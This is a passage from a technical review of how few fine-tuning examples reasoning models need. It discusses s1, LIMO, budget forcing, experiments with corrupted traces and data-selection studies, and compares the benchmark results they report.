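| 59K-full | 53.3 (−13 to 20) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

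The model trained on the full pool solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on s1K. An interval of −13 to +20 points for the difference is about what we would expect if the two models had different results on seven problems, with the full-pool model ahead on four and the s1K model on three. The true difference could be close to zero, or it could be 20 points in favor of more data, nearly as large as the whole gain from fine-tuning. So the study detected no gain from the other 58,000 examples, but it did not rule one out.

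MATH500 gives a narrower interval, which makes a gain of more than about two points unlikely. But the model trained on s1K already solves 93 percent of that test, so there was little room for improvement. The intervals also account only for the choice of test questions. Another training run or another random thousand examples could have given a different result.

The comparison supports careful selection for the hardest problems. On AIME, the random and diverse sets were both clearly worse than s1K, and the model trained on the diverse set scored no higher than Qwen did before fine-tuning. Some of s1K's lead over the random set may come from its larger share of AIME, GPQA and MATH questions. Selection mattered less for the ordinary competition problems in MATH500, where training on the random thousand raised the score from 84.0 to 90.6, almost three-quarters of the gain from s1K.

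Where selection mattered, it took computation that the 7 GPU hours don't include. At an average of 3,600 tokens per trace, Gemini wrote more than 200 million tokens of reasoning, from which the researchers chose 4.7 million. Two Qwen models also attempted about 51,000 questions each, and Claude graded the attempts. Training on a thousand examples saves computing time if the full pool already exists, but anyone starting from nothing would have to produce most of the 59,000 examples first.

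### The same questions with another teacher

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1. They kept the same 1,000 questions and training procedure but had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write new traces. Claude judged 63.0 percent of the new answers correct. They also tested both models on AIME 2025 and added "Wait" up to four times.

| "Wait"s added | s1, AIME 2024 | s1, AIME 2025 | s1.1, AIME 2024 | s1.1, AIME 2025 |
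|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | – | – |

Without budget forcing, the model trained on R1's traces solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and seven more on AIME 2025 than the one trained on Gemini's. Traces from Claude 3.7 gave worse results than R1's. We therefore can't learn much from the number of examples without knowing which model wrote them. This complicates the idea that the examples only bring out abilities the model already has. R1's traces may have brought out those abilities better, or they may have contained methods that Gemini's lacked.

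The best evidence for budget forcing in the table is that s1 solved five more problems over the two exams with four "Wait"s, which is more convincing than the gain of two problems on AIME 2024 alone. But s1.1 gained nothing on either exam. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 60.6 to 63.6 with two "Wait"s, a difference of six questions.

### Later tests of budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues' best-known graph shows s1's accuracy rising steadily as it thinks for longer. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argued that most of this rise comes from the short end of the graph, where the s1 researchers cut the reasoning off early. A model does worse when it has to answer before finishing its solution. Wu found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that s1 started from, so a model can produce such a curve without training on long traces.

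Lengthening the reasoning was less dependable. Using s1's published outputs for AIME 2024, Wu found that s1's score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Even before that, its answers were changing. It solved one problem with one "Wait", then got that one wrong and solved a different one with two. In repeated runs of four other models, two "Wait"s raised the average score by 0 to 3.3 points, and most answers stayed the same. In contrast to the "raspberry" example, Wu describes a model that is asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, gets it wrong, corrects itself after one "Wait", and returns to the wrong answer after another.

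Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out a structural reason for this in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. Budget forcing extends a single line of reasoning, so a model that starts with a misconception has to revise it within that line and can't compare several independent attempts.

Whether the extra thinking helps also depends on the model's training. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers made versions of a 7-billion-parameter model continue their reasoning up to eight times. One version's performance held up best through six continuations and then dipped at eight, while another's got worse throughout.

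Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested s1 itself on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Accuracy rose from 24.8 percent with 500 tokens of thinking to 47.1 percent with 8,000, then barely changed at 12,000 (47.6 percent) and fell to 45.8 percent at 16,000. This pattern agrees with Wu's account. The exact numbers need some caution, because the researchers describe deterministic runs, which on 60 problems can only produce multiples of 1.67 percent, and the reported scores aren't multiples of that.

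Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested that budget forcing might go further on models trained with reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tried this on Qwen3.5-4B after training it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. Appending "Wait" up to four times added nothing on AIME and 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond, even with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The test was unfavorable to budget forcing because the training had rewarded only answers that fit within the short limit.

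Forcing an early answer was much more useful. Before that training, the same model ran out of tokens on 96 percent of GPQA Diamond questions when limited to 4,000. Making it answer at that point raised its score by 56.2 points. The model had often worked out enough to answer but hadn't stopped to do so, so its low score clearly understated its ability.

### Was the reasoning already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the trillions of tokens in Qwen's pretraining data already included large amounts of reasoning. On this account, fine-tuning activated an ability the model already had, and budget forcing extended it. They compare this to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. Yang, one of the s1 researchers, goes further in the thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026). Yang argues that the examples taught the model to format its existing reasoning as an explicit chain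 of thought, and that no post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining did not supply.

The argument rests on how little training was needed, and some of the evidence fits it well. A random thousand examples produced most of the gain on MATH500, and nearly half of s1K's answers were wrong. Yang takes the wrong answers as a sign that the model was learning patterns of reasoning rather than solutions. But a pattern such as checking a result by a second method could be new to the model, and a thousand long demonstrations might be enough to teach it, especially if the model already knows the mathematics.

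Letting the original model try many times can reveal an ability it already has. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and took the most common one, but this still did worse than s1. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared the smaller 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 with its starting model and found that fine-tuning raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in ten attempts by 13.5 percentage points. The training therefore did more than make the model settle on answers it already reached occasionally. But this doesn't prove that the training taught a new ability, because the original model might reason at length too rarely for this to show up in ten or even 64 attempts.

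A model might also score well partly because it has seen the solutions, which is a less interesting kind of latent ability. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the text of some AIME 2024 problems is in models' pretraining data, and some models can complete half of the problems from memory. Memory is unlikely to explain everything, since the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 improved from 7.3 to 21.0 percent on AIME 2025, an exam held after the release of the Qwen model it was built on.

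Even if the reasoning was already in the model, s1 can't show that it came from pretraining, because some of it may have come from Alibaba's post-training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

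## What did LIMO find, and what does its hypothesis claim?

LIMO, short for "Less Is More for Reasoning", came out a few days after s1 and started from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Researchers at GAIR, a generative AI laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, fine-tuned the model on 817 worked mathematics problems and reported that its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. They also proposed a general rule for when so few examples are enough.

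### Two conditions

The LIMO hypothesis is that a model can learn complex reasoning from very few demonstrations if it already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the demonstrations show it how to use that knowledge. LIMO calls such demonstrations "cognitive templates". A template might be a solution that tries an approach, checks an intermediate result, finds a mistake and starts again, a pattern the model can follow on other problems.

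LIMO also describes a threshold for eliciting reasoning, roughly how much demonstration a model needs before the ability appears. It claims that this threshold depends on the two conditions and not on the complexity of the task. A model that knows enough mathematics should therefore need few examples even for very hard problems. The paper never defines the threshold as a number, such as the fewest examples needed to reach a given score, so the hypothesis makes no exact predictions. It does predict that the same examples will help a model less if it knows less mathematics. Consistent with this, an older Qwen model fine-tuned on LIMO's examples scored only 9.2 percent on AIME 2024.

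LIMA's hypothesis was mainly about the format of a model's answers, such as whether a marketing plan has the headings the user asked for. Solving an AIME problem takes more than the right format. A model may be able to find the last digit of a large power when asked directly, but still fail a problem in which that is the third of six steps, because it chose the wrong first step or didn't notice a mistake in the second. LIMO's examples are supposed to change how the model finds an answer.

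Under the hypothesis, the mathematical knowledge comes from pretraining and the template comes from the demonstrations, so the hypothesis would still be true if the template were new to the model. It is therefore a weaker claim about latent ability than Yang's view that the reasoning itself was already in Qwen.

### The February and July versions

There are two LIMO models, and people often quote their scores without saying which one they mean. The researchers released the first model and its dataset in February 2025, and both are still available in the project's code repository, GAIR's *LIMO* (2025). In July, after the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) had accepted the paper, they released a revised version with a new dataset and model.

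| | February 2025 | COLM version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 817 | 800 |
| AIME 2024 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| MATH500 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| CHMath | 75.4 | 84.2 |
| GPQA | 66.7 | 70.7 |

For the February set, the researchers read correct solutions together to work out what the good ones had in common. They then picked examples using both rules and judgements by language models.

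The COLM version replaced this with a procedure that a program can repeat. It began with tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts. A much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the researchers kept the 2,125 problems that it solved only one to three times. Three reasoning models wrote solutions to these. A formula scored each solution on its length and how often it used words that signal checking ("verify"), tentative exploration ("perhaps") and logical connection ("therefore"). The 800 problems with the highest-scoring solutions became the training set.

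Both versions fine-tuned all parameters of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, so the main change was the data. We can't credit the improvement to the scoring formula alone, because one of the three models that wrote the new solutions, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, didn't exist in February. The improvement on AIME is also only about two problems.

As with s1, producing the small final dataset relied on a lot of computation. The model that filtered the problems had been fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, a thousand times as many as LIMO used.

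The repository also reports that the February model scored 44.6 percent on AIME 2025. This is a useful check because the contest took place just after the researchers had trained the model. *MathArena*, a project that tests models on newly released contest problems, found strong signs that AIME 2024 problems had leaked into training data. The model scored 12.5 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which could reflect such leaks, a harder exam, or both. But 44.6 percent is well above any score reported here for the untuned Qwen model on the 2024 exam, so memorised answers can't account for most of LIMO's result.

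### Did more than 800 examples help?

For the COLM version, the researchers also trained models on the best 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 problems from their pool of 2,125.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

The paper's strongest result is that the first 400 examples account for most of the gain. The researchers describe diminishing returns after that, with an early plateau after 800. MATH500 scores are indeed flat after 800, though above 95 percent they had little room to rise. On AIME, however, going from 1,200 to 2,000 examples added 5.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.8 points added by going from 400 to 800. Differences of this size amount to one or two problems, so we can't tell from the data whether the AIME curve had levelled off at 800 or was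 still rising.

The design also puts the larger sets at a disadvantage, because the researchers ranked the problems by the quality of their solutions and each increase in size added lower-ranked examples. Another 1,200 examples as good as the first 800 might have helped more.

These results give some reason to doubt the claim that task complexity doesn't set the threshold. On the easier test, the model trained on 400 examples did as well as the one trained on 2,000, but on the harder test it scored 12.1 points lower. The ceiling on MATH500 could explain part of that contrast, but we would have no reason to expect it if complexity made no difference. A proper test would compare easy and hard tasks that draw on the same knowledge and have equal room for improvement, which the paper doesn't do.

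### Better solutions and harder problems

To test the condition about demonstrations, the researchers took 500 problems that each had several correct solutions from different models. They used their scoring formula to sort the solutions into five levels and trained a separate model on each level. AIME scores fell with each lower level, and the models trained on the best and worst levels differed by about 15 points, or four to five problems.

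All five models were trained on the same problems with correct answers, so the difference must come from how the solutions were written. This is good evidence that a demonstration can do more than supply an answer, and it fits with s1's success despite wrong answers in nearly half its training data. But "quality" was scored by a formula that rewards length and certain words. Different models may also have written the solutions at different quality levels, and s1.1 showed how much the choice of model can matter. So the experiment can't establish whether checking and exploring made the difference or whether any long solution by the best of these models would have worked as well.

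A second experiment varied the difficulty of the problems. The researchers trained models on three sets of 500 problems: easy ones from MATH (levels 1 and 2), harder ones from MATH (levels 3 to 5), and problems from AIME. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. The model trained on AIME problems scored 51.5 percent on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on the easy set. It also scored 91.2 percent on MATH500, though it had not trained on any problems from MATH.

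The hard set had two other advantages. Harder problems get longer solutions, so the model trained on this set had more reasoning text to learn from. The set also included earlier problems from the contest that supplied the test. The gain carried over to MATH500, which comes from another source, suggesting that familiarity with the contest wasn't the whole explanation.

If the score for the easy set was about 16 points below 51.5, it was around 35 percent, or roughly twice the untuned model's score. Long solutions to easy problems were therefore enough to produce about half of the improvement on AIME. Easy problems can't have taught the model much mathematics it didn't already know, so this result supports the hypothesis better than the headline score does.

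### Exams unlike the training data

The researchers also tested whether the reasoning carried over to other material. Several of their tests are in Chinese, a language absent from the training problems. The February model scored 75.4 percent on CHMath, from a national high-school competition; 81.0 percent on Gaokao, from the university entrance exam; and 73.4 percent on Kaoyan, from the graduate school entrance exam. The COLM version reached 84.2 percent on CHMath, compared with 68.5 percent for QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba.

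Qwen could read Chinese exam questions because Alibaba had trained it on large amounts of Chinese text. A few hundred solutions in another language couldn't have taught it to do that. The way of working that the model picked up from the LIMO examples evidently applied in Chinese too, as we would expect if the examples changed its general approach to problems rather than adding particular solutions. However, only the language changed and the subject was still mathematics, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer to other subjects.

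The best evidence on other subjects comes from GPQA, where GAIR reported 66.7 percent for the February model. The OpenThoughts project, which builds open datasets for training reasoning models, tested that model on GPQA Diamond and measured 58.1 percent, a difference of 17 answers on 198 questions. Muennighoff and colleagues had measured the untuned model at 49.0 percent, so LIMO probably did improve on science questions, but by much less than GAIR's figure suggests.

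### One untuned model, two scores

The untuned Qwen model scores 16.5 percent on AIME 2024 in the LIMO paper and 26.7 percent in the s1 paper, though both teams tested the same model on the same 30 problems.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the model once on each problem at a temperature of zero, which removes this randomness. For some problems, they also gave the model the diagrams as code in a drawing language.

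LIMO's figures are averages over repeated attempts. A score of 16.5 percent fits 79 correct answers in 480, or 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, and 57.1 percent fits 274 in 480. Hochlehnert and colleagues list LIMO's result as a single run at temperature zero, but that can't be right, because one run on 30 problems can only give multiples of 3.3 percent. They also found that changing the temperature alone could move a model's score by up to 15 points, so a 10-point gap between the two methods is not surprising.

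Random sampling is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap. On MATH500, the untuned model scored 79.4 in one paper and 84.0 in the other, a difference of 23 problems. The teams used different testing software, and a correct answer counts as wrong if the software doesn't recognise its form. GAIR's code uses fixed rules to grade numerical answers and has Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judge the more complicated ones.

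LIMO reported a gain of 40.6 points in February, and s1 reported a gain of 23.3 before budget forcing. Much of that difference comes from LIMO's lower starting point. Measured from s1's starting score of 26.7, LIMO's gain would be 30.4 points, although this comparison isn't sound either, because the two scores were measured with different methods.

### The comparison with 100,000 short solutions

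The paper's most striking contrast is with a model the researchers trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems. That model scored 6.5 percent on AIME 2024 and 59.2 percent on MATH500. On the February model's card, GAIR's *LIMO* labels these scores "Previous SOTA" (the best earlier result) and gives LIMO's improvement on AIME as 50.6 percentage points.

That label is wrong. The untuned model scored 16.5, so training on NuminaMath had made it worse. There were also much better fine-tuned models, such as one by Bespoke Labs that Muennighoff and colleagues list. It was trained from the same Qwen model on 17,000 examples and scored 63.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 93.0 on MATH500. For GPQA, the same column of the card gives 73.3 percent, which is the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, so the "previous" results come from more than one model.

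The choice of baseline also affects the absolute improvement of 45.8 points across benchmarks reported in the COLM paper's summary. That figure compares LIMO's average of 78.1 percent with the NuminaMath model's 32.3 percent. The untuned model that LIMO started from averaged 49.9 percent, so the improvement over it was 28.2 points, which is still large.

NuminaMath's solutions are short, while LIMO's are long traces written by reasoning models, so the two training sets differ in authorship and style as well as in length and number of examples. The comparison shows that training on many short solutions can damage a model that already reasons fairly well. To find out whether the number of examples mattered, the researchers would have had to train on 800 NuminaMath solutions or on 100,000 long traces.

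### The comparison with 114,000 long solutions

The LIMO paper also reports results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset of 114,000 examples with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. This model scored 50.2 percent on AIME 2024 and 80.6 percent on MATH500, well below LIMO's scores. The researchers suggest that the dataset's problems were too unfocused.

The OpenThoughts team trained the same Qwen model on the same data and got very different results. Its *OpenThinker-32B* (2025) reports 66.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 90.6 percent on MATH500. The team also tested the February LIMO model and s1.1 with its own software.

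| Model, as tested by OpenThoughts | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, first paper | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 86.6 | 58.1 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 64.7 | 49.3 | 89.0 | 60.1 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | 66.0 | 53.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |

On these figures, the model with more data beats LIMO on every test. The testing method probably doesn't explain the reversal. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes averaging five runs on AIME at a temperature of 0.7, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer and no added prompt. LIMO scored 56.7 percent this way, almost the same as the 57.1 in GAIR's own test. On MATH500, the OpenThoughts method scored LIMO 8.2 points lower than GAIR had, yet it scored the model trained on 114,000 examples 10 points higher than GAIR had scored its own version of that model.

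The two teams' models must therefore have differed, or something went wrong when GAIR tested its version. The MATH500 score suggests that something did go wrong. GAIR's version tripled the untuned model's score on AIME but gained only 1.2 points on the much easier MATH500, which is hard to explain unless the model ran out of space to finish its answers or the grader misread them. Either way, GAIR's scores of 50.2 and 80.6 for its version are not good evidence that 800 selected examples beat 114,000.

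The same table gives some support to a more modest version of LIMO's claim. With 1,000 examples, s1.1 came within two points of OpenThinker-32B on three of the four tests. OpenThinker-32B took 2,880 GPU hours to train, compared with about 7 for s1. But the near-tie is uncertain. When the team repeated the measurements for OpenThoughts' newer model, *OpenThinker2-32B*, s1.1 scored 59.3 on AIME 2024 and OpenThinker-32B scored 68.0. The gap had grown from 1.3 points to 8.7, although neither model had changed. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on about a million examples, scored 76.7.

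## Which examples work, and why?

LIMO's comparison of quality levels couldn't separate the effect of sound reasoning from that of length or vocabulary. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by damaging the examples on purpose. If the examples teach mathematics, filling them with false mathematics should ruin them, but if they show the model a way of working, breaking the logical order of the steps should do more harm.

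### Damaging the content and damaging the structure

Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as s1 and LIMO did, but used more data. Training on 17,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1 raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. When they varied the number of traces from 4,000 to 64,000, training on about 16,000 raised the average on four mathematics tests from 54.2 to 69.4, and larger sets still helped somewhat.

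They got similar results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the tuned model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is $d$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $k$, and $r$ is small. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix with $r = 64$, training adjusts the 640,000 numbers in $A$ and $B$ instead of the 25 million in $W$. With 7,000 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, LoRA scored 40.0 on AIME and full fine-tuning scored 33.3, a difference of two problems. On MATH500, LoRA scored 86.6 and full fine-tuning scored 87.8.

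Earlier work had found that LoRA falls behind when training has to add knowledge, so Li and colleagues take LoRA's success at teaching long reasoning as a sign that it requires little new knowledge. This evidence is indirect, because even a few percent of 32 billion parameters can hold many facts.

The main experiment used 4,618 correct mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview. To change only the content, the researchers swapped in traces with wrong final answers, replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait". To change the structure, they used a language model to split each trace into steps at each self-check or change of direction in the reasoning, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other correct traces. They left the written-up solution after the reasoning unchanged.

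| Training traces | Average on four tests (share altered) |
|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Random digits | 64.5 (20%), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%), 2.7 (100%) |
| Keyword sentences removed | 62.3 (20%), 65.9 (50%), 63.0 (100%) |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%), 57.2 (67%), 56.1 (100%) |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%), 53.5 (67%), 49.5 (100%) |
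| Steps from other traces inserted | 63.7 (33%), 52.0 (67%), 44.5 (100%) |

Li and colleagues' table lists the untuned model's average as 56.7, but the model's four scores in the table average 54.2. Gaps of two or three points are probably noise, since removing a fifth of the keyword sentences seemed to do more harm than removing all of them.

Randomising 70 percent of the digits filled the traces with false equations, yet the model kept almost two-thirds of the gain. When all the steps were instead replaced with mathematically sound ones from correct traces, the model ended up almost ten points below where it started. We would expect the opposite if the traces worked by teaching facts.

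Content still matters somewhat, because the score collapsed when every digit was random. When only some digits are random, the errors probably cancel out because they are spread evenly over the wrong digits. If a share $q$ of the digits is random, the original digit appears with probability $1 - q + q/10$, and each of the other nine with probability $q/10$. At $q = 0.7$ these probabilities are 0.37 and 0.07, so a model that learns them still rates the original digit highest. At $q = 1$ all ten digits are equally likely, and the traces train the model to write random numbers.

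Shuffling the steps causes a different problem, because many steps begin by reconsidering an earlier one. A model trained on shuffled traces opened more than 92 percent of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on traces with inserted steps sometimes wrote a "Case 2" without a Case 1.

Long answers and reasoning keywords were not enough either. After training on traces with 67 percent of the steps deleted, the model wrote answers nine times as long as before and used 45 times as many reasoning keywords, but its average score didn't improve.

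Li and colleagues also trained on a set of about the same number of short NuminaMath solutions, and the average fell to 43.8. This comes close to the equal-sized comparison that the LIMO paper lacked, and it shows that even a few thousand short solutions can damage this model.

### Do the answers have to be right?

Nearly half the answers in s1's training data were wrong, and several other studies found that wrong answers do little harm. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 50 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview. They tested it on 256 problems from AIME and HMMT, another American mathematics contest, with 64 attempts at each. The model scored 19.3 percent after training on correct traces and 21.2 percent after training on incorrect ones.

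*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a larger effect. Training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 53.3 percent on HMMT, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3 and 33.3 percent. But the filter had removed more than half the examples, mostly long attempts at hard problems. Filtering by answer can therefore do more harm than good, but this doesn't mean wrong traces are better than right ones.

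Correct answers matter more when the model can barely do the task. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested three small base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The models solved almost none of the puzzles before fine-tuning. Training on wrong solutions raised their scores to between 16 and 21 percent, while training on correct solutions raised them to between 34 and 38 percent. Wrong solutions still show the model how to search, but apparently not as well as correct ones.

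### Length and difficulty

For chat assistants, choosing the examples with the longest responses is one of the simplest selection rules and one of the best. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. When GPT-4 compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on LIMA's examples, it preferred the long-response model's 46.3 percent of the time and the LIMA model's 28.3 percent. The long-response model also beat versions trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples and on the 1,000 that ChatGPT had rated highest. ChatGPT had given most of the long responses only 3.5 out of 5, so AlpaGasus's filter would have removed them.

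Language models that act as judges tend to favour long answers, and Zhao and colleagues ran several checks for this:

- Google's PaLM 2, used as a second judge, also preferred the model trained on long responses.
- They prevented the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which made the lengths similar. Both judges still preferred the model trained on long responses.
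- People who had been told to ignore length preferred it to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0 percent of 425 comparisons.
- Doubling the token limit for their best model made its answers over a third longer, but its win rate on a standard set of prompts barely moved, from 7.88 to 7.83 percent.

These checks are strong evidence that longer output alone doesn't explain the win over Alpaca. The evidence for the win over LIMA is weaker, because the human raters and the matched-length tests covered only the Alpaca-based rivals. The model trained on LIMA's examples also did better on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, averaging 55.9, against about 54 for the model trained on the longest Alpaca responses and 53.1 for the untuned model. With Llama-2-13B, training on the long responses no longer beat training on LIMA's examples in GPT-4's comparisons.

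*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found that choosing long responses beat choosing by quality, by diversity or at random. Its explanation is that long responses are closer to how people write. But length can't be the only factor, since LIMA's responses average twice the length of those Zhao and colleagues selected. When they had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite their 1,000 selected responses with better structure and detail, the win rate nearly doubled, from 3.16 to 6.00 percent.

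Length has a modest effect on reasoning too. Du and colleagues kept the same 50 problems and chose solutions of different lengths. The score rose from 19.7 percent with solutions of about 2,400 tokens to 23.3 percent with 6,000, then fell to 22.3 percent with 8,000.

Du and colleagues also tested difficulty while keeping solution lengths similar. Training on hard, medium and easy problems gave scores of 19.4, 21.0 and 21.2 percent. This suggests that longer solutions explain part of the advantage harder problems had in LIMO's experiment. They may not explain all of it, because even the easy problems in this test were at competition level, much harder than LIMO's easy set.

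### When careful selection pays

If length and a coherent way of working matter most, a random sample of suitable traces should do almost as well as a careful selection. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on random sets of correct R1 traces. With at least 500 traces of normal or greater length, the model scored about 90 percent on the AIME questions they classed as medium, up from about 10 percent before fine-tuning. It didn't matter whether the traces covered algebra, geometry or another branch of mathematics. A set built to resemble the test did only about one point better than a random one.

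Sun and colleagues sorted the questions by how well existing models, including s1.1 and LIMO, did on them, so the 90 percent is partly a result of how they defined "medium". But this doesn't affect comparisons between training sets. Models trained on the shortest traces or on Gemini's traces did worse.

In s1's selection experiment, by contrast, a random thousand examples did clearly worse on AIME than the chosen thousand, probably because the pools differed. Sun and colleagues drew from mathematics traces that all had R1's style and correct answers, while s1's pool also contained crosswords and law-school questions. Careful selection helps most when a random draw would include many unsuitable examples.

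Work on general assistants has reached similar conclusions with larger pools of examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used six automatic methods to choose 10,000 examples from a collection of more than a million, and compared them with five random draws. On Qwen2-7B, the random draws averaged between 57.0 and 59.3 across several benchmarks, and the selected sets averaged between 54.0 and 59.6. No method did significantly better than random selection on either of the two models or two collections tested. With only five random draws, the comparison could miss a gain of about a point, but one method needed five to seven days on eight GPUs to choose its examples.

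Some of these methods selected for unintended traits. One was meant to find difficult instructions but picked very short ones, averaging 42 tokens. Scoring examples one at a time can also fill a set with near-duplicates. When Xia and colleagues grouped the examples into clusters and then took the highest-scoring ones from each, the worst method improved by about five points on Llama3-8B. Choosing long examples from each cluster produced a score of 56.2 on that model, better than any random draw, but on Qwen2-7B it was no better than random selection.

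Selecting examples does help when developers know what task the model will be used for. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions from the target task. Their method runs each candidate example through the model, averages the model's internal representations of it into one vector, and picks the candidates whose vectors are closest to those of the samples. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 5.8 million. Models trained on the selected sets scored 50.5 on average, compared with 41.1 for models trained on random draws balanced across the sources.

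On grade-school mathematics, the score doubled from 16.5 to 33.9. Most other methods did worse than random selection. Comparing millions of examples also takes computation, and when Ivison and colleagues included it, their method was more efficient than random selection only for sets of about 326,000 examples or more. For a set of a thousand, training on a larger random sample would usually take less computation.

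Removing examples can also hurt performance. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, found that filtering 583,000 examples by difficulty or by length lowered scores. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety.

### Twenty traces, or one problem

Far fewer than a thousand examples can be enough. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 20 QwQ traces, showing it each one 50 times, and it scored 17.1 percent on their contest problems. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model specialised in mathematics, scored 11.7 percent. Putting the same 20 traces in Qwen2.5-32B's prompt gave only 5.4 percent, so ordinary prompting did not produce the same ability. That prompt would have held about 70,000 tokens, however, and the model may not have been able to use it well.

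*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) applied critique fine-tuning to a single problem. The method, introduced earlier in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), gives a model a prompt containing a problem and a proposed solution, and trains it to write a critique instead of a solution.

The problem asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, given the pressure. Ten models wrote 100 solutions to it, and seven stronger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, critiqued each solution. After filtering, 600 critiques remained, totalling about 370,000 tokens, or roughly half as much text as LIMA's training set. Wang and colleagues also used 500 other problems with known answers to decide which version of the trained model to keep. "One problem" is accurate as a count of questions, but it understates how much information went into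 the training.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3 |
| None, as measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 32.2 |
| 600 correct solutions to the one problem | 22.9 |
| 40,900 problems with solutions | 28.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on the one problem | 40.2 |
| 600 critiques on the one problem | 42.2 |

The gain is 10 to 15 points, depending on which measurement of the untuned model is the baseline. Training on six hundred correct solutions to the same problem made the model worse, so the critiques must contain something useful that the solutions lack. They check many different attempts line by line, and variety seems to help. When all 100 solutions came from one model, the average was 37.6 or 38.7, depending on the model.

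The critiques didn't have to be right every time, either. The sample critique printed in the paper accepts an answer of 12 miles per hour, but the correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Its check gives 1,728 × 4 ÷ 256 as 32, when it is 27. As with Li and colleagues' random digits, a model can learn the habit of checking even when the arithmetic in the examples is wrong.

### Is the student copying its teacher?

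One objection to nearly all of these studies is that the traces came from models that could already reason at length, so s1 and LIMO may simply have copied that ability from a stronger teacher.

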